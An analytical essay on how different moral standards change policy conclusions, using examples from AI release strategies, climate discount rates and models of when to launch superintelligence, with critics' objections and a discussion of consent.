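Open release loses points under every standard, but it still ranks first under the income standard, where its lead falls from 1.4 points to 0.4. That standard puts a weight of only 0.1 on safety, so staged release would move ahead only if open release lost more than 14 points on safety. A minister who holds the income standard could accept that the new danger counts against open release and still choose it. A shared direction is therefore much weaker than dominance, under which no standard in the range ranks the rejected option higher.

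The danger does change the map of weights. With I, P and F again standing for the weights on income, the poorest and the future, open release now beats staged release when

10I + 3P − 9F > 7I + 8P + 6F,

or 3I > 5P + 15F. Its corner of the map shrinks from 14 percent to about 6. Some people who favored open release should change their minds, but finding out who they are requires their weights, which directional analysis was supposed to do without.

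How much this matters depends on the kind of decision. The length of testing can change by a month or a week, so a shift in the balance of reasons changes the best answer for anyone who gives safety some weight. A choice among four fixed policies, however, can stay the same even after a large shift. Bostrom and colleagues offer their directions as criteria for judging proposals that others have yet to write, and don't claim to settle such choices.

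### Directions that conflict

New circumstances often give reasons both for and against the same policy. Suppose the technology turns out to be both more profitable and more dangerous, so that open release's income score rises from 10 to 12 and its safety score falls from 1 to -9. Its total changes by 2I − 10F, which is a gain of 0.6 under the income standard, a loss of 0.6 under the poverty standard and a loss of 7.8 under the future standard. The extra income counts for open release and the extra danger counts against it under every standard, but whether the total rises or falls depends on the standard.

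Superintelligence has this structure. Bostrom and colleagues want beneficial applications soon, but they also want developers to take extra care, which may take time. Someone who hopes AI will cure aging before they die has a strong reason to want speed, while someone who cares mainly about later generations can wait. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the importance of speed depends on a person's values but don't say how to weigh it against safety. When Bostrom returned to timing in 2026, he assumed a standard.

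Stabilization and continuity can conflict too. To prevent a catastrophic failure of cooperation, Bostrom and colleagues consider favoring a path that gives one actor a decisive advantage, or creating intensive global surveillance. But they also want to avoid unnecessary concentration of power. They partly reconcile these aims by calling for drastic measures only if catastrophe would otherwise follow, though a government may have to build the surveillance system before it knows whether that condition holds. Pace thought global surveillance seemed "terrible on the face of it" and wondered whether it was premature to go straight to that remedy.

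Better design can ease some conflicts. A government that can't keep up with AI could make decisions faster, with somewhat less public debate, or it could slow AI down enough for ordinary procedures to work. Bostrom and colleagues accept either approach, but slowing AI down delays its benefits.

### Where people start

The formula f_Y(X) starts from a person's present view, so any error in that view carries over to the result. If a minister already wants far too much testing, doubling it makes the mistake worse. Using the formula can also mean counting the same fact twice. A minister who settled on four months after reading about the new danger shouldn't double that to eight. In practice, few people can tell how much of their view already reflects what they expect from AI.

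The desire for continuity also depends on the starting point, because someone who thinks the present distribution of wealth is unjust has less reason to protect it. Bostrom and colleagues note that people might want to prevent abrupt changes in who holds wealth because of a social contract theory, or simply because they expect to lose. The paper concedes that people who are now poor would gain on average if everyone swapped places at random, but replies that people who favor redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want a smaller gap between rich and poor, which swapping places would not produce. That is a fair answer to egalitarians, but a poor person who just wants to be better off could still welcome the upheaval.

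A standard that gives an objective no weight may not shift at all. In the testing example, someone who puts no weight on safety wants no testing, and doubling zero still gives zero. A rule that adds to X avoids this, but then the analyst has to explain why a person should care about something they previously thought worthless. Sometimes there is an indirect reason. For example, people who see no value in equality for its own sake might still support it if mass unemployment threatened to cause riots. Others, such as the planner who cares nothing for animals, have no such reason even when circumstances change.

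### Which directions the authors leave out

Bostrom and colleagues require each direction on the list to pass a basic test of universalizability, meaning roughly that people could want it as a general rule. Suppose advanced AI gave each of two rival countries a stronger reason to harm the other. An analyst could summarize this simple pattern as "put greater emphasis on attacking each other", but the test excludes such advice because nobody would want everyone to follow it.

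This makes sense for advice to the whole world, but it can mislead a minister in one country. Superintelligence might give every government a stronger reason to race ahead of the others, yet "race harder" would probably fail the test too. A minister who read only the list of desiderata would see caution and cooperation there and might underestimate how strongly other governments were tempted to race. The body of the paper does warn that races should be prevented. The test is also a normative rule, and a minister who puts national advantage first could reject it.

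Bostrom and colleagues claim only to be "somewhat neutral" among common views, ideologies and the private interests of influential actors. The girl in Azerbaijan isn't an influential actor, and her interests count here because others care about fairness. They don't list the standards in their range or test each direction against each standard. Pace thought the arguments were reasonable and made no big leaps, but he wasn't sure what the paper was for or how many of the important desiderata it had captured. His best guess was that Bostrom had written down the obvious policy implications of his earlier work as a starting point. To check that a direction holds across the range, an analyst would have to list the standards and work out the shift under each, which is much of the work the method was meant to save.

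## Climate policy: how far the choice of standard changes the numbers

People with very different standards can agree that governments should cut carbon emissions because of the harm to later generations, yet disagree about how much to spend on it. Climate economists have measured the effect of such disagreements more fully than researchers in most other fields. *The Methodology of Positive Policy Analysis* (Robert and Zeckhauser, 2010) takes more of its examples from climate policy than from any other area, partly because disagreement is so common there.

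Much of the dispute concerns the discount rate. Economists who estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, use this rate to convert losses spread over centuries into a single present value. In the first Trump administration's estimates, raising the rate from 3 to 7 percent divided the social cost of carbon by seven.

### The Ramsey formula

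Economists often build the rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who published a mathematical theory of saving in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. Pure time preference, δ, is the yearly percentage by which well-being counts for less just because it comes later. Inequality aversion, η, works like the exponent in the American formula for weighting dollars by income, but is applied across generations rather than between rich and poor people alive today.

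Suppose consumption grows by 2 percent a year and η is 2. A person living one year from now consumes 1.02 times as much as a person today, so an extra dollar is worth 1.02⁻² ≈ 0.96 times as much to them. This is a fall of about 4 percent, or η times g. Adding a δ of 1.5 percent gives a discount rate of 5.5 percent.

A higher η expresses greater concern about inequality, but as long as the economy grows, it means doing less for later generations, because they will be richer than we are. This may surprise an egalitarian. If later generations will be poorer, a higher η means doing more for them. With no pure time preference, an η of 2 and consumption falling by 1 percent a year, the discount rate is −2 percent, and a trillion dollars of damage in 100 years counts as $7.5 trillion today.

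### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these inputs began in 2006, when the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the British government that called for deep emissions cuts soon. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel Prize for work that included the climate-economy model DICE, thought cuts should start modestly and grow.

| | Pure time preference (δ) | Inequality aversion (η) | Growth (g) | Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years |
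|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

The last column is a trillion dollars divided by (1 + r)¹⁰⁰. At Stern's rate, a government should be willing to pay up to $249 billion now to prevent the loss, about 53 times as much as at Nordhaus's rate.

That ratio overstates the effect on climate policy as a whole, because emissions also do harm much sooner than a century from now, and discounting reduces nearer losses less. Raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 percent divides the value of a loss 100 years away by 45, but it divided the social cost of carbon by only seven.

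Stern and Nordhaus also disagreed about future economic growth, which is a question of fact. Combining each man's values with the other's growth forecast shows how much this disagreement mattered.

| | Growth of 1.3% | Growth of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Stern's δ and η | 1.4%, $249 billion | 2.1%, $125 billion |
| Nordhaus's δ and η | 4.1%, $18 billion | 5.5%, $4.7 billion |

Switching from Stern's forecast to Nordhaus's halves the $249 billion. Switching from Stern's values to Nordhaus's divides it by about 14.

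*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) attributes the dispute largely to a single normative parameter, pure time preference. This was the most debated parameter, but it accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates. The rest comes from the product of inequality aversion and growth.

### Taking values from the market

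The growth rate is a forecast, while δ and η mostly express values, though δ can also include a factual estimate. Stern thought that a person's date of birth should not affect how much their well-being counts, and he set δ at 0.1 percent rather than zero only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out before the benefits arrive.

Nordhaus chose δ and η so that the formula would match the return people actually earn on capital. His main reason was that money spent on cutting emissions could go into other investments. A dollar that earns 5.5 percent a year grows to $211 in a century, while one that earns 2 percent grows to about $7. If those were the choices, later generations would be better off inheriting the first investment, even after paying for some climate damage. Using market returns also meant that Nordhaus didn't have to impose his own ethical views.

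The argument works only if somebody actually makes the better investment and leaves the proceeds to the people whom climate change hurts. Otherwise the compensation is only hypothetical, as it is in cost-benefit analysis. Market returns also reflect the saving decisions of people alive now, many of whom are saving for their own old age. People born in the next century can't take part in those markets. Nordhaus made a value judgment when he let his empirical estimate of the return on capital determine how much later generations count.

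A government that can't choose between the rates could look for a policy that does tolerably under all of them. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy* applies such a rule to disagreement about the discount rate as well as to uncertainty about the climate. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best available policy under a given discount rate and account of the climate. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

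In the invented example with three standards, the minimax regret rule picks staged release, whose largest regret is 1.9 points, under the future standard. Every other policy has a regret of at least 6.1 points under at least one standard. The rule doesn't require credences, but like averaging, it depends on the exchange rate between standards.

### What economists and philosophers recommend

Surveys give a better picture of how far experts in general disagree than two professors with opposite views do. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed economists who had published on discounting. They asked which rate a government should use for effects at least a century away, which values each expert would give the parts of the Ramsey formula, and what range of rates each would be comfortable recommending. The same team later put identical questions to philosophers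 who had written on the subject, and Nesje, Drupp and colleagues compare the two groups in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*.

| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 197 of 627 | 29 of 46 |
| Respondents who gave any numbers | 185 | 15 |
| Median discount rate | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Mean discount rate | 2.27% | 2.27% |
| Median pure time preference | 0.5% | 0% |
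| Median inequality aversion | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Comfortable recommending 2% | 77% | All but one who answered |

The experts as a group are closer to Stern. At a 2 percent discount rate, the trillion dollars of damage is worth $138 billion today. Fewer than 20 percent of the economists, and only one philosopher, would be comfortable recommending a rate above 5 percent.

The economists agree only loosely. In a 2015 version of their paper, Drupp and colleagues reported that the economists' preferred rates ranged from 0 to 10 percent, although more than 90 percent of them would accept some rate between 1 and 3 percent. The trillion dollars is worth $370 billion at 1 percent and $52 billion at 3 percent, a sevenfold difference even within that narrower range.

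The philosophers' figures also rest on very few people. Some questions drew only ten numerical answers, and almost half of the participants gave no numbers. People who reject the whole approach are probably more likely to skip these questions, in which case the medians describe the philosophers most willing to work within it. Several respondents doubted that anyone should settle the matter by asking experts. One economist wrote that economists have "very little special expertise in knowing the 'right' number", and one philosopher wanted the rate decided by political deliberation.

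### The same path for different reasons

Nesje and colleagues then ran an updated version of DICE with each group's median values for δ and η, which were 0.5 percent and 1 for the economists and 0.075 percent and 1.25 for the philosophers. The philosophers' medians differ slightly from those in the table because the team included only experts who had answered both questions. Under either set of values, the best emissions path held warming to about 1.4°C at the end of the century, and the social cost of carbon in 2020 was slightly more than $200 a ton.

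The two paths are close because the differences in values offset each other. The philosophers put less weight on the mere passage of time, which lowers the discount rate, but more on inequality, which raises it when later people are richer. The two rates are equal when

0.5 + g = 0.075 + 1.25g,

which gives g = 1.7 percent and a discount rate of 2.2 percent for both groups. If growth stopped altogether, the rates would be 0.5 and 0.075 percent, and the trillion dollars would be worth $607 billion by the economists' values and $928 billion by the philosophers'. One philosopher in the survey guessed that growth could lie anywhere between 2 and −2 percent because of climate change. The agreement therefore depends partly on a forecast that some of the people agreeing don't share.

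The reasons given outside the formula differed even more. Zero was the most common answer on pure time preference in both groups, given by 25 percent of the economists and 64 percent of the philosophers. Some economists defended a positive figure by appealing to people's actual preferences. A philosopher appealed to the Confucian idea that we may care more about those nearest to us, with the preference fading to zero over a few generations. Members of both groups would accept a small positive figure to allow for the risk of catastrophe.

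Another philosopher gave an inequality aversion of 0 for wrongful harm to later generations, including climate change, and 1.5 for everything else. Since this respondent also rejected pure time preference for such harm, the discount rate for climate damage would be zero, and the same dollar amount of damage would count equally whenever it happened. The respondent seems to think that a victim's future wealth does not entitle a polluter to discount the injury. This is a standard about rights, and the respondent expressed it as a number only because the survey required one.

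Only about a fifth of each group recommended the rate that the formula gives from their own answers. The economists who objected to the formula mostly wanted technical additions, for example to allow for uncertainty or for nature becoming scarcer. The philosophers were more likely to question whether adding up well-being is the right approach. The title of the 2023 published version, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, is a fair description of the findings.

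The agreement is still useful to a minister who has to set a discount rate this year. Most of the experts who answered would accept 2 percent, so the minister doesn't need to know which of them has the right theory. It is less useful for deciding who should pay for emissions cuts, because the formula compares people only across time and treats everyone alive at a given time as one average person. One economist in the survey proposed giving policymakers a set of feasible paths for consumption, temperature and the distribution of income, and letting them choose. A group at Delft University of Technology has built a model for doing something close to this.

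### JUSTICE

The group's model, JUSTICE, divides the world into 57 regions and runs year by year from 2015 to 2300. Its economic equations come from a descendant of Nordhaus's models. Each region's output produces emissions, which raise the temperature, and the higher temperature destroys part of each region's output. A region can pay to cut its emissions.

Most models of this type contain one fixed social welfare function. The Delft group made the function adjustable, so an analyst can change the standard and keep the factual equations. The group's first paper on the model described four standards. The utilitarian standard maximizes total well-being, and the prioritarian standard gives extra weight to the worst off. The egalitarian standard also counts inequality between regions as bad in itself. The goal of the sufficientarian standard is to keep everyone above a minimum.

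The group models disagreement about justice separately from uncertainty about facts. In *Decision-Making under Normative Uncertainty*, Zatarain Salazar, Biswas and Kwakkel (2026) explain that the two call for different remedies, which is much the same reason Robert and Zeckhauser gave for sorting disagreements. A policy that holds up well however the climate changes may still be unjust, and one that everybody finds fair may fail if the economy grows differently than expected.

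A model can also evaluate policies on several goals without combining them all into one score. Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, used 12 groups of countries and two goals, high world output and low temperature. They trained policies under 100 weightings of the two goals and discarded any policy that another one dominated on those goals, which left 22.

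The study examined three of the remaining policies: one that favored the climate, one that favored output and a compromise. The compromise spread emissions more equally between regions than either of the others. The climate policy may require poor countries to hold down emissions while they still need to grow, and the output policy probably lets rich countries emit more. The study did not vary the standard of justice, so it shows only that the choice of goals already affects who bears the burden.

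Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel (2026), in *Normative Uncertainty Dominates Near-Term Mitigation Policy Decisions in Integrated Assessment Models*, varied the normative standard. The prioritarian standard led to deeper emissions cuts than the utilitarian one in every population and economic growth scenario they used. Developed regions also made a larger share of the cuts under the prioritarian standard, whereas the utilitarian standard spread them more evenly around the world. A minister in a poor country might therefore prefer the prioritarian plan even though it requires deeper cuts globally.

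Part of this contrast comes from how the group turned each standard into a formula. In one published set of equations, the utilitarian version averages consumption across regions before allowing for the falling value of an extra dollar. Suppose two regions have equal populations, one consuming $50,000 per person and the other $5,000. A cost of $100 per person lowers the average by $50 whichever region pays it, so the formula gives the same result in both cases. Many utilitarians would object that the $100 hurts far more in the poor region, and would want the rich one to pay. The utilitarian version also keeps time discounting because that is common practice in utilitarian analysis, which may explain some of the difference in pace. The labels "utilitarian" and "prioritarian" therefore each cover several value choices, and finding out which choice drives a result requires changing them one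 at a time.

The policies are also far from what a government could adopt. In the 2025 study, every region pursued the same global goals, whereas real countries put their own interests first. The model also allowed drastic emissions cuts from its first year. Biswas and colleagues call those cuts infeasible and offer the results as a range of alternatives for negotiators to discuss.

### How much of the variation comes from values

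In modelling results from 2026, differences in normative assumptions explained more than half of the variance in how much emissions should fall by 2050. Uncertainty about population and the economy explained the next largest share, and uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions explained the least. The economic uncertainties became more important later in the century.

The share of variance in discount rates that comes from values depends on which standards and which facts the analyst varies. Combining Stern's and Nordhaus's values with their growth forecasts gives discount rates of 1.4, 2.1, 4.1 and 5.5 percent, and values account for 88 percent of the variance among them. If the analyst keeps the two growth forecasts but uses the median economist's and philosopher's values from the DICE runs, the rates are 1.8, 2.5, 1.7 and 2.575 percent. Growth then accounts for nearly all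 of the variance, and values for less than 1 percent.

| Whose values the analyst includes | Share of variance due to values | Share due to growth |
|---|---|---|
| Stern and Nordhaus | 88% | 10% |
| Median economist and median philosopher | Under 1% | 99% |

The remainder comes from the two acting together. Both rows are valid, but a minister who saw only the first would probably hold a debate about ethics, while one who saw only the second would commission better economic forecasts. An analyst who reports such a share should therefore also report the range of standards used to calculate it.

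The choice of factual model can matter just as much. In the 2023 paper *Exploring the impact of modelling assumptions on distributive justice using JUSTICE*, the group (Biswas, Akoluk and colleagues) ran three of the standards with two climate modules. With the older module, from one of Nordhaus's models, the egalitarian standard led to 12°C of warming and the prioritarian one to only 0.5°C, less than the world had already experienced. With a newer module called FAIR, all three standards led to 4°C or more, and the utilitarian one produced the most warming. The group adopted FAIR for its later work because it represents the climate more realistically. An analyst who had used only the older module might have blamed egalitarianism for the extra warming.

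## When to build superintelligence: one model under different standards

Climate economists who disagree about how much later generations count arrive at different carbon prices. On superintelligence, the same disagreement can move the best launch date by decades. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes a person-affecting standard, under which only existing people count, and looks for the best date. He leaves the impersonal standard, which also counts people who might come to exist, for later work. He also sets aside digital minds, which were prominent in policy directions he had earlier helped draw up.

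### A risky operation

Opponents of building superintelligence sometimes compare it to Russian roulette, while Bostrom compares it to surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging if it did what its builders intended. Refusing to build it would therefore also lead to deaths that it could have prevented.

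His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to about 0.07 percent, the rate among healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone immediately with probability x, it raises average life expectancy when

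(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which gives x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. Even a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that people have now.

The limit depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add and who would get them. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. A commenter on the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong suggested that perhaps only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would. Averaged over 8 billion people, their extra years would add about four and a half hours to life expectancy, and the limit would fall to about 0.001 percent.

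Bostrom told another commenter that it would be misleading to read the result as meaning that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The result shows only that building superintelligence would raise life expectancy if the risk is below that level. His later models add considerations that the first one leaves out.

### Waiting for safety research

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's second model, safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year, while the average person runs a 1-in-40 chance each year of dying before the launch. The wait that gives the longest life expectancy is

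t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, r is the rate at which research reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before (1/40) and after (1/1,400) a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best launch date is today.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, so r is about 0.105. The best wait is 8 months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait is 9.4 years. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, because after that another year of research adds less to life expectancy than another year of ordinary deaths takes away.

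The optimal wait is longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate pace. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the optimal wait in the model is zero if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10 percent, and 1.7 years if it falls by 90 percent. Very slow research reduces the risk too little to justify waiting, while very fast research removes most of it after a short wait.

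Bostrom doubts that research will proceed at a steady rate. He expects the fastest progress just after a company has a system capable of artificial general intelligence but before it releases the system widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent for the next year and 5 percent for five years after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent.

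If early research is much less productive than late research, it can make sense to hurry to the late stage and then pause, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a scenario where AGI would normally arrive in ten years and the risk starts at 20 percent, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

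The person-affecting standard determines whose interests count, but not how to value a year of life in the distant future. Bostrom adds three assumptions about this, one at a time, and each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The table uses a risk that falls by 10 percent a year.

| Assumption added | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
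| Later years count 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are averse to gambling with their lifespan | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting shrinks the benefit here, whereas in climate policy it shrinks later damage, which is why it is often seen as reckless. At 3 percent a year, 40 years of expected life count as about 18 and 1,400 years count as about 33, so the limit of 97 percent in the first model drops to about 44 percent. The effect reverses if life after the launch would be much better than life now, because impatient people then want the better life sooner.

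Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, and the last row accounts for this. Bostrom uses an estimate from health economics of how quickly extra years lose value. Adding it lengthens most waits, but if the risk starts at 50 percent, the launch still goes ahead at a risk of about 21 percent.

A change in the facts can matter more than any of these. If researchers found another way to stop aging, far fewer people would die during a pause. If AGI is already available and the risk starts at 50 percent, such a breakthrough would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5 percent. One LessWrong commenter complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. This seems fair, since the case for hurrying depends on superintelligence being the only realistic treatment.

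### The old, the sick and the poor

People with less time left have more reason to hurry. With a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of about 4 months for someone with 10 years to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose and more to gain.

A prioritarian standard therefore favors an earlier launch than one that weights everyone equally. In the climate models, the prioritarian standard required more caution, in the form of deeper emissions cuts, but here it requires less because the main concern is the illness and poverty that people already face. This assumes that the benefits reach people who are ill and poor. If the rich got the treatments first, the poor would be taking the same risk for a smaller benefit.

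The old have fewer years left than the young but have already lived more, so whether they are worse off depends on which years we count. Bostrom rejects counting the years already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it.

On a rival view, which he calls the "full cup", dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. This view would lengthen the wait considerably. In a strict version, years after 70 count for nothing, so a successful launch gives a 30-year-old who would otherwise reach 70 no extra years that count. If the launch doesn't improve life either, any risk is too high. If it makes life twice as good, the highest acceptable risk is 50 percent instead of nearly 99 percent.

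Bostrom replies that people who find extra decades unappealing are picturing illness, loneliness and decline, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it can't show whether the seven-hundredth year of a life would be worth as much as the thirtieth. Most of the 1,400 years in the first model are far beyond anyone's experience.

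### Adding future people

None of these changes gives any weight to people who don't exist yet. The following calculation, which is new here, adds them to a simplified version of Bostrom's model. Let a successful launch be worth a total of 1 to all present people and a total of N to all future people. Someone might choose a large N because they expect a great many future people, or a small N because they care little about them. Assume that a failed launch is worth 0 to both groups.

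If the chance of success is S, launching now is worth S(1 + N). After a year, 1/40 of present people have died, but the chance of success has grown by some proportion g, so launching then is worth

S(1 + g)(1 − 1/40 + N).

Waiting is better when g is greater than about 1/40 divided by (1 + N). If future people count for nothing (N = 0), a year's delay has to raise the chance of success by a relative 2.5 percent, for example from 80 percent to 82 percent. If N is 999, the required increase is 0.0025 percent, for example from 80 percent to 80.002 percent.

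Repeating the comparison year by year gives the best date. The table again uses a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The last column adds a 0.1 percent yearly chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity during the wait.

| Weight of future people (N) | Rise in the chance of success that justifies a year's delay | Best wait, and risk at launch | The same, with other extinction risks |
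|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 5 months, 19% | 5 months, 19% |
| 1 | 1.25% | 7 years, 10% | 6 years, 10% |
| 9 | 0.25% | 26 years, 1.3% | 20 years, 2.3% |
| 999 | 0.0025% | 84 years, 0.003% | 29 years, 1% |

The wait in the first row is 3 months shorter than Bostrom's because this version ignores the value of the years people live before the launch. The other rows show that the choice of standard affects the wait far more than discounting or risk aversion did. Even someone who gives all future people combined only as much weight as the present population would wait years longer than the person-affecting standard recommends.

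For someone with a high N, ordinary mortality hardly affects the launch date, because future people lose nothing if the launch comes a year later. The date depends instead on how likely humanity is to destroy itself in some other way while it waits. Two people who both put N at 999 could disagree by 55 years because one expects no such danger and the other expects a 0.1 percent chance of it each year.

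Being unsure about N doesn't help much either. If an analyst averages the standards, weighting each by its credence, a 10 percent credence that N is 10,000 and a 90 percent credence that it is 0 have the same effect as certainty that it is 1,000. This is another case in which a high-stakes standard largely determines the result.

Another LessWrong commenter tested the same point by recalculating the best waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With the 20 percent starting risk used above, the best wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. If people would give up half, the best wait was at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's basic table. The method fixes the size of the sacrifice regardless of how much good it does, so it fits badly where safety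 research achieves nothing. But accepting a life expectancy of 1,008 years hardly makes a person selfless, and that much generosity is enough to remove most of the urgency.

### What the standard cannot see

A commenter used two cases to show how strange it is to ignore future people. In the first, a launch has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives everyone a very long life. In the second, a launch is certain to kill 97 percent of people, chosen at random, and gives the rest a very long life. Life expectancy is the same in both, so they are equally good under the first model. Most people would call the second case monstrous, but anyone who cares about humanity's survival has a reason to think the first case is even worse, since it will probably leave nobody alive.

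Bostrom replied that deliberately killing a random group may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the numbers match. He added that people who care about equality may object to the second case because it divides people sharply into winners and losers. Both points are reasonable explanations of why the second case is bad, but neither explains why human extinction should count for no more than the deaths of the people alive at the time.

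Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, and the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, in a comment on LessWrong, raise a related objection that doesn't require counting future people. Existing people want more than long and pleasant lives. Many want their children to do well and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. A standard that counted everything existing people want would indirectly give future generations some weight.

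Bostrom's replies to Kulveit vary in strength. He observes that old people who care about their grandchildren might accept a later launch, while young people who care about their parents might accept an earlier one, so the effects of caring about family could roughly cancel out. He thinks AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better. His only reply about the wish for humanity to continue is that it belongs in the analysis he set aside. That concedes the most important part of the objection, because this wish has no obvious counterpart to offset it.

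People disagree about how strong the wish is. Oliver Habryka, another commenter, pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, and argued that hardly any politician would be indifferent if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations, and often leave those generations with debt. Both can be right, because a society can care much less about future people than about present ones and still care enough to set N at 1 rather than 0. Even that change lengthens the wait from months to years.

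### Conditions that readers may drop

Bostrom told Kulveit that he would not argue that the person-affecting standard is correct. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view, or as one group of delegates in a moral parliament, and thinks it helps to study each part separately. He had spent much of his earlier career studying the impersonal standard in this way.

Häggström calls the passage in which Bostrom chooses his standard "a kind of deniability clause", because Bostrom can tell readers who object to the recommendation that it is only the result of a calculation, while readers who like it can treat it as his advice. Häggström thinks a researcher is responsible for which analysis he publishes now and which he postpones. Kulveit similarly expects people to quote the surgery comparison and forget the conditions.

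Bostrom answers that the subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", states the restriction up front. The conclusion says that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own, and the LessWrong version begins by warning that it leaves out important factors. But he conceded to Kulveit that people would probably misuse the paper in this way. Habryka's criticism of the wording is also hard to dismiss, because the paper calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding "if only existing people count". Under an impersonal standard the analogy is poor, because a patient's death in surgery doesn't prevent everyone else's descendants from being born.

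### Consent

Häggström notes that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, and he thinks builders should have it from a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence. A surgeon needs a patient's consent even though the operation risks only that patient's life, and a company that launched superintelligence would risk everyone's. Häggström doesn't ask for unanimity, because one refusal would then stop the launch forever.

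In response to a similar point from Kulveit, Bostrom says that the patient makes the final decision but may still want someone to work out the odds. An analyst can study the consequences of each date without taking a position on who should choose the date. Bostrom also expects the actual decision process to fall short of full legitimacy, so he thinks it more useful to ask which way people should try to nudge that process.

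This defends the calculation, but consent still matters to the date. Someone who holds that nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death without their agreement would consider a launch without consent wrong even if it added a thousand years to everyone's life expectancy. Like the standard that rejects secret policies, this one removes an option from the ranking and can't be turned into a weight. Under it, the right time to launch is whenever enough people agree, which might be next year or never.

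A majority rule would impose the decision on everyone else. If 60 percent of people accepted the risk, more than 3 billion others would face it without having agreed to it. If the majority refused, terminally ill people who wanted to take the chance would lose it. A launch that went wrong would kill people in the first group, while disease would kill those in the second. People who think killing is worse than failing to save will therefore want a higher bar for launching than for waiting, but people who count only deaths will not.

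### A permanent ban

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed in the United States by Sen. Bernie Sanders and Casar in autumn 2026, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had safety rules in place. Sanders's office describes the ban as permanent and the pause as temporary in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill had not become law by early December.

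Giving great weight to future people is not enough to justify a permanent ban. In the calculation above, someone with an N of 999 stops waiting after 84 years because the risk eventually becomes tiny. According to Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard disaster as almost certain and want a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favor building superintelligence after a very long delay. A person who cares about future generations would have to believe, to support a permanent ban, that the risk will stay high whatever researchers do, or that humanity can have nearly as good a future without superintelligence.

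A person-affecting standard can also support a permanent ban if the facts are bad enough. In Bostrom's model, with a 3 percent discount rate and no improvement in quality of life, never launching is best if the risk is 50 percent and safety research makes no progress. Never launching is also best for young people under the strict "full cup" view if superintelligence would lengthen lives without improving them.

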